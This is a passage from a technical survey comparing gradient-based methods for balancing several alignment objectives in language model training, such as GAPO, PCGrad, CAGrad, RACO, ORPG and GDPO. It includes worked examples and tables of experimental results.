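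ĝ_i = g_i / ‖g_i‖^p,

and then finds the shortest vector in the convex hull of the rescaled gradients. With p = 0 this is MGDA. With p = 1 every gradient has length 1, and with p = 2 a gradient of length 3 becomes one of length ⅓. Rescaling doesn't change where a gradient points, so the result is still a common ascent direction. The gains are no longer equal, however. Among objectives with positive weights, they are in proportion to ‖g_i‖^p.

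For the worked pair with p = 1, the rescaled gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each has a weight of ½, so the update is (0.15, 0.35). J_1 gains 0.44 and J_2 gains 0.21, which is the same ratio as the lengths of their original gradients, 3 and √2. The raw updates differ in length, so the table compares steps of length 1.

| Update | Direction | Gain in J_1 | Gain in J_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.89, 0.45) | 2.68 | −0.45 |
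| MGDA | (0.24, 0.97) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | (0.38, 0.92) | 1.15 | 0.54 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | (0.51, 0.86) | 1.54 | 0.34 |

Li and colleagues argue that a long gradient marks an objective that still needs work, so that objective should gain more. But a gradient can also be long because its reward is on a large scale. Only p = 1 removes this effect. With p = 1, multiplying a reward by ten leaves the direction of the update unchanged, while with p = 2 it shifts the update in favour of that reward.

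With two objectives and p = 1, the weights are always ½, because the two scaled gradients have equal length and the point closest to the origin on the line between their tips is the midpoint. GAPO therefore has no optimisation problem to solve. It divides each gradient by its length and averages the results, which raises both objectives unless the gradients are exactly opposed. The division is the only difference from a weighted sum.

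### Adding preferences

GAPO, like MGDA, has no setting for how much a user cares about each objective. Li and colleagues add one in P-GAPO, which drops the search for the shortest vector and updates along

λ_1 g_1/‖g_1‖ + … + λ_m g_m/‖g_m‖,

where the preferences λ_i are positive and add up to 1. This is a weighted sum of gradients whose weights, λ_i/‖g_i‖, change at every step.

P-GAPO no longer guarantees that every objective rises. With two objectives, both rise only if the cosine between their gradients is above −λ_min/λ_max, where λ_min is the smaller preference and λ_max the larger. For preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 the limit is −0.25, and for 0.6 and 0.4 it is −0.67. The gradients in the worked example have a cosine of −0.71, so even with preferences of 0.6 and 0.4 the update lowers the less favoured objective.

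P-GAPO's preferences also differ from the weights in a weighted sum. Between the two ends of a Pareto front, the gradients are exactly opposite, and a weighted sum stops where the weighted gradients have equal lengths. P-GAPO makes the gradients equal in length before applying the preferences, so if the preferences are unequal, the weighted gradients never cancel and the update keeps moving towards the favoured objective's own optimum.

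For example, suppose a model chooses between a helpful response with rewards (1, 0) and a harmless one with rewards (0, 1). The reference model chooses each half the time, and each objective includes a KL penalty with β = 1. Optimizing a weighted sum leads the model to choose the helpful response 55% of the time if the weight on helpfulness is 0.6, and 65% if it is 0.8. With exact gradients and enough small steps, P-GAPO reaches 73% with either weight, which is the optimum for helpfulness alone, and the weight affects only how fast it gets there.

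In real training, estimated gradients contain noise, so their measured lengths don't shrink to zero near an optimum, and P-GAPO then behaves more like a weighted sum. Training runs also end before they converge. The trade-off a given preference produces may therefore depend on batch size, learning rate and run length.

### The cost of separate gradients

A full gradient for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and these methods need one for each objective. Li and colleagues save memory by using only the gradients of the model's last layer, but this weakens the guarantee. The inner product of two gradients over the whole network is the sum of their inner products in each layer, so objective weights that suit the last layer may still produce an update that lowers one of the objectives.

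Computing the weights requires little computation by comparison. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025), which proposes a method that needs less, puts the requirement at n²d operations for n objectives and d parameters and calls it prohibitive. For two objectives and 7 billion parameters, that is 28 billion operations. Training on a single token takes more, about 42 billion at the usual estimate of six per parameter, and a batch contains thousands of tokens. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found the extra computation negligible with four objectives.

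The larger computational load comes from running a separate backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient, for each objective. Sener and Koltun reduced this to a single pass by minimising an upper bound on ‖d‖², computed from gradients with respect to the network's internal representation of the input. Their bound applies to networks with a shared encoder and a separate output part for each task, but a language model trained on several rewards normally shares every layer across them.

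### GAPO on Mistral-7B

Li and colleagues tested GAPO with PPO, using the same version of Mistral-7B and the same helpfulness and harmlessness rewards as in their single-reward runs. They compared it with plain MGDA, *Safe RLHF*, and Fast RL, which adjusts the weights in a weighted sum during training. The table gives the reward models' scores on Anthropic's test prompts and on those of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used for training.

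| Method | Helpfulness, PKU | Harmlessness, PKU | Helpfulness, Anthropic | Harmlessness, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| *Safe RLHF* | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on every score. With p = 1, most of the gain on PKU-SafeRLHF was in harmlessness, and the share of harmless answers rose from 79.64% to 83.82%. MGDA and Fast RL scored about the same on PKU-SafeRLHF, and Fast RL scored higher on both objectives on Anthropic's prompts. Rescaling the gradients therefore seems to have mattered more than looking for a common ascent direction.

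*Safe RLHF* did poorly on harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect this was because the starting model already nearly met the method's limit on harm, so training soon reduced the weight on harmlessness. This explanation does not involve gradient conflict.

No run used a fixed weighted sum with equal weights, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of rescaling. It is also unclear which update GAPO's runs used. In the main text, the weights multiply the rescaled gradients, but in an appendix on training details they multiply the original losses. With two objectives and p = 1, the appendix's formula is an equally weighted sum, and on the worked pair it would lower J_2.

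As in the single-reward runs, the reward models used in training also scored the answers. Li and colleagues separately asked GPT-4o to compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's, using 129 ordinary requests to judge helpfulness and 83 prompts designed to elicit harm to judge harmlessness. On these small sets of prompts, GAPO with p = 1 beat *Safe RLHF* and was competitive with the two models trained on single rewards. It also did much better than GAPO with p = 2, although the reward models had scored the two versions almost equally on Anthropic's prompts.

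The test of P-GAPO does include fixed weighted sums, with weights on helpfulness of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO did better in most cases at 0.4 and 0.6, while the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Li and colleagues explain that at the extremes the weighted sum optimizes the main objective almost directly, without having to balance two. But the same number represents different trade-offs in the two methods, so comparing the fronts is fairer than comparing runs with matching preferences. P-GAPO's front looked better overall, but each front had only four points, and other weights might have brought the weighted sum closer.

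### MGDA-Decoupled: dividing by the loss

Vári-Kakas and colleagues argue that scaling every gradient to unit length discards a useful signal, because a nearly optimized objective then counts as much as one that has barely improved. Their method, MGDA-Decoupled, divides each gradient by the objective's current loss L_i, finds the weights that make the weighted average of these rescaled gradients as short as possible, and applies those weights to the original gradients.

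When two gradients conflict, the objective with the smaller ratio ‖g_i‖/L_i gets the larger weight. The inverse, L_i/‖g_i‖, is how far the parameters would have to move for the loss to reach zero if the slope stayed the same, so it is a rough estimate of the distance to that objective's optimum. The estimate is reasonable only if the loss can get close to zero, which a DPO loss can't do if labellers contradict one another.

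The two-parameter problem on which equal weights were so slow shows the intended effect. In terms of objectives to maximise, it is

J_1 = −θ_1² − (θ_2 − 1)² and J_2 = −20[exp((θ_1² + θ_2² − 1)²) − 1].

J_1 is highest at (0, 1), and J_2 is highest everywhere on the circle of radius 1, which includes (0, 1). Training starts at (0.8, −0.2), where the two losses are nearly equal. There, g_2 is about eight times as long as g_1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.74.

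| Method | Steps to reach (0, 1) |
|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 265 |
| MGDA with unit-length gradients | 319 |
| GroupDRO, which raises the weights of objectives with higher losses | 823 |
| Equal weights | 1,201 |
| Plain MGDA | did not arrive |

With equal weights, the large gradient g_2 moves the parameters straight to the circle, and they then move slowly along it. MGDA-Decoupled starts with a weight of about 0.91 on J_1, which makes the two gradients' contributions similar in size. Plain MGDA stalls near the circle. J_2 has a zero gradient everywhere on the circle, so every point there is Pareto stationary, but only (0, 1) is Pareto optimal. The problem suits methods that correct for unequal gradients. It doesn't test how a method handles a trade-off, since one point is best for both objectives.

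If the weights are applied to the original gradients, the update may no longer be a common ascent direction, which the test problem doesn't show. For the gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1), the update raises both objectives only if the first loss is between about 0.82 and 1.5 times the second. If the first loss is twice the second, the weights are 14/29 and 15/29, and the update raises J_1 by 2.79 but lowers J_2 by 0.41.

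Vári-Kakas and colleagues then used DPO to train two small chat models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on UltraFeedback. This dataset has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, rated for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the highest-rated response in the dataset. The table gives the net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

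| Method | Gemma-2-2b | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained starting model | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| Ordinary DPO on the summed ratings | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| GroupDRO | 15.3 | −60.9 |
| MGDA with unit-length gradients | 14.4 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled had the highest net win rate for both models. Vári-Kakas and colleagues report gains over the starting models of 2.3 percentage points for Gemma and 4.7 for Qwen. The gains over equal weights are smaller, about 1.2 and 0.7 points. MGDA-Decoupled also beat equal weights on each of the four objectives for both models, by between 0.3 and 1.4 points. The significance tests compare each method with the starting model, so they don't establish that MGDA-Decoupled is better than equal weights. Unit-length gradients, the idea behind GAPO with p = 1, did no better than equal weights on either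 model.

The language-model experiment did not include plain MGDA, so it can't show how much dividing by the loss contributed. Every DPO loss starts at log 2, so MGDA-Decoupled and plain MGDA take the same first step and differ only once the losses become unequal. Vári-Kakas and colleagues suggest that the data contained few conflicts. The four objectives share the same prompts and responses, honesty and truthfulness overlap, and the strong pull towards the reference model (β = 0.5) tends to align the gradients. They expect larger gains for objectives that are more directly opposed, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

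## Projecting or bounding the conflicting part of the update

MGDA updates along the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which can be far from the direction that raises the sum of the rewards fastest. Other methods start from the sum of the gradients, or from a user's weighted sum, and change it only to deal with a conflict. PCGrad and its variants subtract the part of one gradient that opposes another. CAGrad and RACO search for a better direction within a fixed distance of the sum.

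### PCGrad

Yu and colleagues proposed PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", in 2020. It leaves two gradients alone unless their inner product is negative. If they conflict, it replaces them with

g_1′ = g_1 − (⟨g_1, g_2⟩/‖g_2‖²) g_2 and g_2′ = g_2 − (⟨g_1, g_2⟩/‖g_1‖²) g_1,

and updates along g_1′ + g_2′. Each new gradient is at right angles to the other objective's original gradient, so to first order a step along it leaves the other objective where it was.

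PCGrad changes the example gradients, (3, 0) and (−1, 1), into (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 1), which add up to (1.5, 2.5). A small step along this sum raises J_1 by 4.5 and J_2 by 1 per unit of step size, whereas a step along the sum of the original gradients would lower J_2 by 1.

Objective i gains ‖g_i‖²(1 − cos²), where cos is the cosine between the two gradients, so both objectives rise unless the gradients are exactly opposed. The gains are proportional to the squared gradient lengths, so the objective with the longer gradient still gains more. GAPO with p = 2 divides the gains in the same proportion, and for two conflicting gradients the two methods give the same direction.

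PCGrad can also be written as a weighted sum whose weights change at every step. Fang and colleagues show that the weight on g_i is 1 − ⟨g_1, g_2⟩/‖g_i‖², which here is 4/3 for g_1 and 5/2 for g_2. Subtracting part of g_1 therefore has the same effect as giving g_2 more weight.

With more than two objectives, PCGrad takes each gradient in turn and projects it against the others in random order. A later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. For example, three equally long gradients at 120° to one another have no common ascent direction. In this case, PCGrad either stops or takes a step that raises one objective and lowers another, depending on the random orders.

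Yu and colleagues analyse the case of two objectives. If both are concave and the step size is small enough, PCGrad converges either to the maximum of J_1 + J_2 or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. PCGrad stops at such a point even if one gradient is much longer. For example, with gradients of (3, 0) and (−1, 0), both projected gradients are zero, although a step along the plain sum would raise J_1 by 6 and lower J_2 by only 2. The gradients are exactly opposed everywhere between the ends of a Pareto front, so PCGrad can stop anywhere on it. Weighting the objectives doesn't help, because scaling the gradients doesn't change the cosine between them. Yu and colleagues argue that gradients estimated from small batches are noisy and are rarely exactly opposed.

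Their second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step raises J_1 + J_2 at least as much as one plain step:

- The cosine is no higher than −2‖g_1‖‖g_2‖/(‖g_1‖² + ‖g_2‖²), so the gradients must conflict strongly, differ greatly in length, or both.
- The objectives curve sharply along the plain update.
- The step size is above a certain minimum.

The worked pair fails the first condition because its cosine is −0.71, and the condition requires −0.77 or lower. At the same angle, g_1 would have to be at least 2.4 times as long as g_2, but it is only 2.1 times as long. The theorem requires a minimum step size because it concerns plain gradient steps that overshoot. These conditions are sufficient, so PCGrad may also do better when they don't hold.

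The early evidence came mostly from vision and robotics. Yu and colleagues used PCGrad to train a single policy that solved all ten simulated robot-arm tasks in the MT10 benchmark, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half. Liu and colleagues later measured success rates of 72% for PCGrad and 49% for joint training on a benchmark also called MT10. Each of these tasks had its own episodes, whereas the different rewards for a language model often score the same responses.

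Researchers have since applied PCGrad to language models. *MCPDisCo* (2026) uses the two-sided projection to train tool-using agents, but cautions that it doesn't guarantee improvement when steps are finite and gradients are noisy. *CoCoA* (2026), a method for adapting models to different cultures, adjusts the strength of each projection according to how far the objectives are from their targets. Replacing this projection with a plain weighted sum of the same gradients left CoCoA's results essentially unchanged.

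### Protecting one objective

The simplest way to protect one objective from the other is to keep its gradient unchanged and project only the other gradient. Protecting J_1 in the worked pair gives (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1). J_1 then gains 9, as much as it would from g_1 alone, but J_2 falls by 2, twice its loss under the plain sum. J_2 loses more because the projection removes the part of g_2 that lowers J_1 but leaves the part of g_1 that lowers J_2.

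One-sided projection therefore prioritizes one objective and does not reconcile the two. Both objectives may still rise if the unprotected gradient is long enough, which at this angle means more than 1.4 times as long as the protected one. Protecting g_2 instead gives the update (0.5, 2.5), which raises J_1 by 1.5 and J_2 by 2.

Such a priority makes sense when a company fine-tunes a model on a customer's data, because a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the company has a small set of trusted safety examples. At each step, it computes one gradient from the customer's data and another from the safety examples. If the two conflict, it projects the customer's gradient and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. It then adds the two, weighting the safety gradient by ρ, which is 1 by default. The safety objective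 is the negative KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the fine-tuned model's on the safety examples, so it rewards the model for answering dangerous requests as it did before.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of sentences, using 1,000 examples of which 5% to 25% were harmful. Without a defence, the model gave unsafe answers to 49.4% of harmful test prompts on average. SafeGrad reduced this to 4.0%, while accuracy on the sentiment task fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%.

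The projection does not account for all of this difference. When 20% of the data was harmful, the results were as follows.

| Method | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| No defence | 54.1% |
| Safety examples mixed into the customer's data | 32.7% |
| Projection, with ordinary supervised training on the safety examples | 11.7% |
| Projection, with the KL objective | 4.4% |

The last improvement comes from changing the safety objective. The drop from 32.7% to 11.7% may come partly from giving safety more weight. Mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 others gives them a small share of each update, while SafeGrad draws a separate batch of them at every step. The comparison does not include a plain sum of SafeGrad's two gradients, which would separate the effect of the weight from that of the projection.

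*NeuronGuard* (2026) addresses the same problem by choosing at random which of the two gradients to project, so neither objective has fixed priority. For the worked pair, the sum of the gradients after projection would be (3, 1) half the time and (0.5, 2.5) the other half. On average, J_1 would gain 5.25 and J_2 would not change.

### CAGrad

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from the average gradient g_0 and looks for a better update d nearby. It chooses the d that maximises the smallest gain,

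min_i ⟨g_i, d⟩, subject to ‖d − g_0‖ ≤ c‖g_0‖.

The constraint keeps d inside a ball around g_0, and c sets the ball's radius as a fraction of the length of g_0. With c = 0, the update is the average gradient. As c grows, the update's direction approaches MGDA's.

As with MGDA, there is no need to search over all the model's parameters. The smallest of the gains equals the smallest gain over all mixtures g_p = p_1 g_1 + … + p_m g_m, with weights p_i that are non-negative and add up to 1. For a given mixture, the best point in the ball lies as far as possible from g_0 in the direction of g_p. It therefore remains only to find the weights that minimise

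⟨g_p, g_0⟩ + c‖g_0‖‖g_p‖,

and the update is

d = g_0 + c‖g_0‖ · g_p/‖g_p‖.

The second term is a correction of fixed length, which points towards the objectives that would otherwise gain least.

For the worked pair, the average gradient is (1, 0.5), which has length 1.118, so with c = 0.5 the correction has length 0.559. J_2 gains less than J_1 at every point in the ball, so the correction points along g_2 and equals (−0.395, 0.395). The update is about (0.605, 0.895), which raises J_1 by 1.81 and J_2 by 0.29.

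CAGrad does not guarantee that every objective rises. For this pair, both objectives can rise only if c is above 0.32, because a smaller ball contains no common ascent direction. The table compares the updates with MGDA's for steps of length 1.

| Update | Direction | Gain in J_1 | Gain in J_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting g_1 | (0.95, 0.32) | 2.85 | −0.63 |
| Plain sum or average | (0.89, 0.45) | 2.68 | −0.45 |
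| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.56, 0.83) | 1.68 | 0.27 |
| PCGrad | (0.51, 0.86) | 1.54 | 0.34 |
| MGDA | (0.24, 0.97) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Protecting g_2 | (0.20, 0.98) | 0.59 | 0.78 |

CAGrad and PCGrad take similar steps here but can stop in different places. If c is below 1, CAGrad's correction is shorter than g_0 and can't cancel it. Every small enough step therefore raises the average objective, and CAGrad stops only at a stationary point of that objective, where g_0 is zero. Liu and colleagues prove that it converges to such a point. If c is 1 or more, they prove only that it converges to a Pareto stationary point.

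On the ten robot-arm tasks, CAGrad reached a success rate of 83%, compared with 72% for PCGrad and 90% for a separate policy for each task. With fifty tasks, CAGrad reached 52%, PCGrad 50% and the separate policies 74%.

### RACO

Chen and colleagues adapted CAGrad to preference data in a method called RACO, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. RACO has no reward model. Each objective has its own labels for which response is better, and J_i is the negative of the DPO loss on those labels. The user supplies a weight w_i for each objective. At each step, RACO does the following:

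1. It computes a gradient g_i for each objective from a batch of preference pairs.
2. It forms the weighted gradient g_0 = w_1 g_1 + … + w_m g_m.
3. It finds CAGrad's correction weights p_i around this g_0.
4. It clips each correction weight to the user's weight: p̃_i = min(p_i, w_i).
5. It updates along g_0 + c‖g_0‖ · G/‖G‖, where G = p̃_1 g_1 + … + p̃_m g_m.

If G is zero, the update is g_0 alone. With two objectives, step 3 has an exact formula and needs no iterative search.

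The clipping in step 4 is new. When a user puts most of the weight on one objective, g_0 points mostly along that objective's gradient, and the other objective has the smallest gain. CAGrad maximises the smallest gain, so most of its correction goes to the objective the user cares about least. In runs with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Chen and colleagues found that CAGrad gave the second objective a large share of the correction.

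They illustrate the problem with two prompts, each with two responses. The objectives always prefer opposite responses. The user's weights are 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad's first correction weights are 0.69 and 0.31, and the correction points partly against g_0, with a cosine of −0.46. Clipping changes the weights to 0.05 and 0.31, which raises the cosine to 0.98. The table gives the values of the objectives for ordinary gradient steps, where higher values are better.

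| Method | J_1 (weight 0.05) | J_2 (weight 0.95) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.41 | −0.41 | −0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 1 step | −1.47 | −0.37 | −0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | −1.39 | −0.39 | −0.44 |
| RACO, 1 step | −1.51 | −0.33 | −0.39 |
| Weighted sum, 100 steps | −2.87 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | −1.77 | −0.19 | −0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | −2.19 | −0.12 | −0.22 |

Only unclipped CAGrad raises both objectives in its first step. RACO's first step lowers J_1 even more than the weighted sum's, because RACO's correction is nearly parallel to g_0 and mainly lengthens the step. After 100 steps, the weighted sum has the highest weighted objective, which is essentially the best possible value. By then all three methods are on the Pareto front of this small problem, to the precision of the table, so they differ only in the trade-off they have reached.

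Clipping also has no effect in the most extreme case of over-correction. If CAGrad puts the whole correction on one objective, clipping reduces that weight, but step 5 restores the correction to its full length. Chen and colleagues prove that for two objectives the clipped and unclipped updates are identical in this case. For the worked pair with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and c = 0.4, both methods give an update of about (1.58, 0.82), which lowers J_2 by 0.75, while the weighted sum alone would lower it by 2.

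### Where RACO converges

Let J_w = w_1 J_1 + … + w_m J_m be the user's weighted objective. Chen and colleagues assume that the gradients change smoothly, that the step size η is small enough, and that c is below 1. They prove that after T steps the smallest squared length of ∇J_w so far is at most

−2J_w(θ_0) / (η(1 − c²)T).

The numerator is positive because DPO objectives are never above zero. Any point that the parameters converge to is therefore a critical point of J_w. It is also Pareto stationary, because the weighted gradients cancel there.

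RACO's limit points are critical points of the same weighted objective that a plain weighted sum maximises, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a better Pareto front. The bound is tightest at c = 0, where RACO is the plain weighted sum, and is 2.8 times as large at c = 0.8. The proof uses no property of the correction except its length, so the same guarantee would hold for a correction of that length in a random direction.

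A second theorem shows that clipping speeds up training when there are two objectives. It compares RACO with unclipped CAGrad, using a lower bound on how much J_w rises in one step. This bound improves as the correction's direction gets closer to that of g_0, and clipping never moves the correction's direction further away. But the bound is best when the correction is parallel to g_0, and in that case RACO only takes a longer weighted-sum step, without addressing the conflict.

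A better Pareto front would have to come from something else. The two methods may reach different critical points of J_w, which can have many because a language model's objectives are not concave in its parameters. Training may also stop long before either method converges, as in the small example.

### RACO on summaries and safety questions

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, another method that trains on preference data without a reward model. They first trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on the Reddit summaries, with quality and conciseness as the objectives and five weightings from 0.8/0.2 to 0.2/0.8. On 2,000 held-out pairs, they measured the average of σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)) for each objective, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the preferred response for that objective relative to the other response.

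With unequal weights, the two other methods generally improved the favoured objective and worsened the other one. RACO improved both and had the best Pareto front for both models. When a pair's two labels are opposite, its scores on the two objectives always add up to 1, so no method can improve their sum. Any rise in the sum must come from the pairs on which quality and conciseness agree, about 40% of the full dataset. RACO therefore seems to have learned more from these pairs, perhaps because the conflicting pairs had too much influence on the weighted-sum update.

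Clipping helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and less near equal weights. In a second test, Chen and colleagues had two scoring models grade newly written summaries on quality and faithfulness to the original post. RACO again had the better front, especially at unequal weights.

To test RACO on safety, they trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on BeaverTails. RACO balanced the reward models' scores for helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods did. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, RACO was slightly less harmless than the others but much more helpful.

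GPT-5.1 also compared the answers, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO's win rates against the two baselines ranged from 53% to 77% across the four models. With a weight of 0.2, RACO won fewer than half of its comparisons with at least one baseline on two of the models. These percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts that counts a tie as half a win. The standard error would then be about five points, so half of the win rates at the 0.8 weight are hard to distinguish from 50%.

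RACO also had an extra setting to tune, c. Chen and colleagues tried several values and used 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model and 0.8 for the base models. The weighted sum is RACO with c = 0, so RACO with a tuned c can hardly do worse than the weighted sum on the data used to choose c.

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses RACO's update to train models on two to five objectives. It compares ways of choosing which preference labels to collect and trains every model with the same update, so it does not test whether the update helps.

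### ORPG

Fang and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, objective-wise reconciled policy gradient (ORPG), samples a group of responses to each prompt, as GRPO does, and computes a separate advantage for each reward. It then applies PPO's clipped objective to each reward to get one gradient per reward. If two gradients conflict, ORPG uses PCGrad's two-sided projection when the objectives have equal priority and a one-sided projection when one has higher priority.

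PCGrad does nothing when gradients agree, but ORPG also adjusts their relative sizes in that case. Let s = g_1 + g_2 be the plain sum, and let

v = g_1/√‖g_1‖ + g_2/√‖g_2‖.

Dividing each gradient by the square root of its length makes their lengths less unequal. If one gradient was nine times as long as the other, it becomes three times as long. ORPG rescales v to the length of s and mixes the two:

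z = (1 − α)s + α‖s‖ · v/‖v‖, with α = λ · cos(g_1, g_2).

The update is z, rescaled to the length of s. Fang and colleagues set λ to 0.25, so v never has more than a quarter of the weight. When the gradients are at right angles, α is zero and the update is the plain sum, which the projection also gives. The update therefore doesn't jump when a conflict begins.

Because z is a positive combination of two agreeing gradients, both objectives still rise to first order. Fang and colleagues prove that, among vectors of the same length as s, the update minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances to s and the rescaled v. This result describes the rule exactly but doesn't show that the rule leads to a better policy.

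The change to a single step can be very small. If the gradients are (3, 0) and (1, 1), their cosine is 0.71 and their sum is (4, 1). ORPG changes this sum to about (3.99, 1.05), a turn of less than one degree. J_2 gains 5.04 instead of 5, and J_1 gains 11.96 instead of 12. Even so, Fang and colleagues attribute most of ORPG's improvement in helpfulness and safety to this rule, based on their component tests.

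ORPG must compute and store two full gradients, but it combines them using only their squared lengths and inner product. The rule as tested handles two objectives. With more, some pairs may agree while others conflict, and Fang and colleagues leave open how to combine the gradients in that case.

### ORPG on Qwen3-4B

Fang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B for 100 steps on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, giving helpfulness and safety equal priority. They compared ORPG with three methods that combine the rewards before computing a gradient. GRPO adds the rewards, GDPO puts them on a common scale first, and GD²PO also filters out conflicting signals. The table gives averages over three training runs and three sets of test prompts.

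| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| GD²PO | 5.17 | 6.46 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

ORPG's lead was far larger than the variation between runs, and it was largest on Alpaca's own test prompts, where the objectives probably conflict least. On those prompts, ORPG beat the best competing score by 0.61 on helpfulness and 0.76 on harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where most prompts fit categories of harm, the margins were 0.14 and 0.03. As in the GAPO experiments, the reward models used in training also graded the answers, and these runs had no KL penalty, so part of the gain may be specific to those reward models.

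In mathematics, the rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. ORPG gave priority to correctness by protecting the correctness gradient when the two gradients conflicted, and by comparing lengths only among correct answers, so a wrong answer earned nothing for being short. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks when responses are cut off at different lengths, and the average number of tokens at the longest limit.

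| Method | Accuracy at 2,048 tokens | At 4,096 | At 8,192 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.76% | 53.66% | 65.52% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 51.09% | 60.40% | 60.69% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 51.94% | 59.00% | 59.35% | 1,392 |
| GD²PO | 52.31% | 59.84% | 60.26% | 1,456 |
| ORPG | 47.04% | 59.00% | 66.66% | 2,554 |

At the longest limit, ORPG shortened responses by 19% and was the only method that kept the starting model's accuracy. The other three cut length by about half or more and lost around five or six points of accuracy. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, however, all three were at least four points more accurate than ORPG. ORPG had the largest hypervolume over the three limits, 0.523 compared with 0.513 for GD²PO and 0.493 for the starting model. This lead is much smaller than its accuracy lead at the longest limit because ORPG reached a different trade-off and did not dominate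 the other methods.

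## Combining rewards or advantages before the gradient is taken

MGDA, PCGrad and their relatives need a separate gradient for each objective, and every gradient costs another backward pass through the model. Many methods avoid this cost by combining the objectives earlier, while each response still has only one score or advantage per reward. They can do so because the policy gradient is linear in the advantages. For any weights w_i,

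w_1 g_1 + … + w_m g_m = E[Σ_t (w_1 A_1(s_t, y_t) + … + w_m A_m(s_t, y_t)) · ∇log π_θ(y_t|s_t)].

Computing the left side requires m backward passes, while the right side requires one. The two sides differ slightly under PPO because its clipping depends on the sign of each token's advantage, and a combined advantage can have a different sign from its parts. They are equal at the first update on each batch.

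Methods that work with advantages respond to conflicts between rewards, but they can't detect gradient conflicts directly, because those also depend on how the gradients of different tokens overlap.

### Standardising the total or each reward

With several rewards, GRPO normally adds them up and then standardises the total within each group of responses. As a result, different combinations of rewards can produce the same advantages. Suppose a model writes two responses to each of two prompts, and each response can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 for being brief. On each prompt, one response earns nothing. The other response is brief but wrong on the first prompt, giving totals of 0 and 1, and both brief and correct on the second, giving totals of 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both cases, so the response that is brief and correct gets no more credit than the one that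 is only brief.

GDPO, a 2026 method whose name is short for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, reverses the order. It standardises each reward within the group and then adds up the results:

A_i(k) = (r_i(k) − mean(r_i)) / std(r_i), and A(k) = w_1 A_1(k) + … + w_m A_m(k),

where r_i(k) is reward i for response k. A reward that is the same for the whole group contributes zero. The first prompt's advantages are still −1 and +1, but the second prompt's become −2 and +2. As He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, describe, GDPO then standardises these sums once more across the whole batch. This keeps the overall size of the updates steady and preserves the difference between the two prompts, whose advantages become ±0.63 and ±1.26.

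MO-GRPO (Ichihara et al., 2025) also standardises each reward separately before adding them, but it omits the batch-wide step. Standardising is meant to stop the reward with the largest spread from dominating. If two rewards are uncorrelated and one has ten times the standard deviation of the other, its correlation with their plain sum is also ten times as high. After separate standardisation, both rewards correlate equally with the sum.

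Dividing a reward by its standard deviation is the same as changing its weight from w_i to w_i/std(r_i). The standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt, so the developer's weights no longer fix how much one reward counts relative to another. With equal weights, in a group of 64 answers where one is correct and half are brief, a point of correctness counts about four times as much as a point of brevity. If half are correct and only one is brief, brevity counts about four times as much instead.

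The same division magnifies noise in a reward that the model has nearly mastered. In an example from He and colleagues, four responses get almost the same first reward, with random deviations of −0.05 for the first response and +0.05 for another. Only the first response succeeds on the second reward. Standardising turns the deviations into −1.41 and +1.41, so the first response's advantage is 1.73 − 1.41 = 0.32. The response with the +0.05 deviation gets a higher advantage, −0.58 + 1.41 = 0.84, even though it fails on the second reward.

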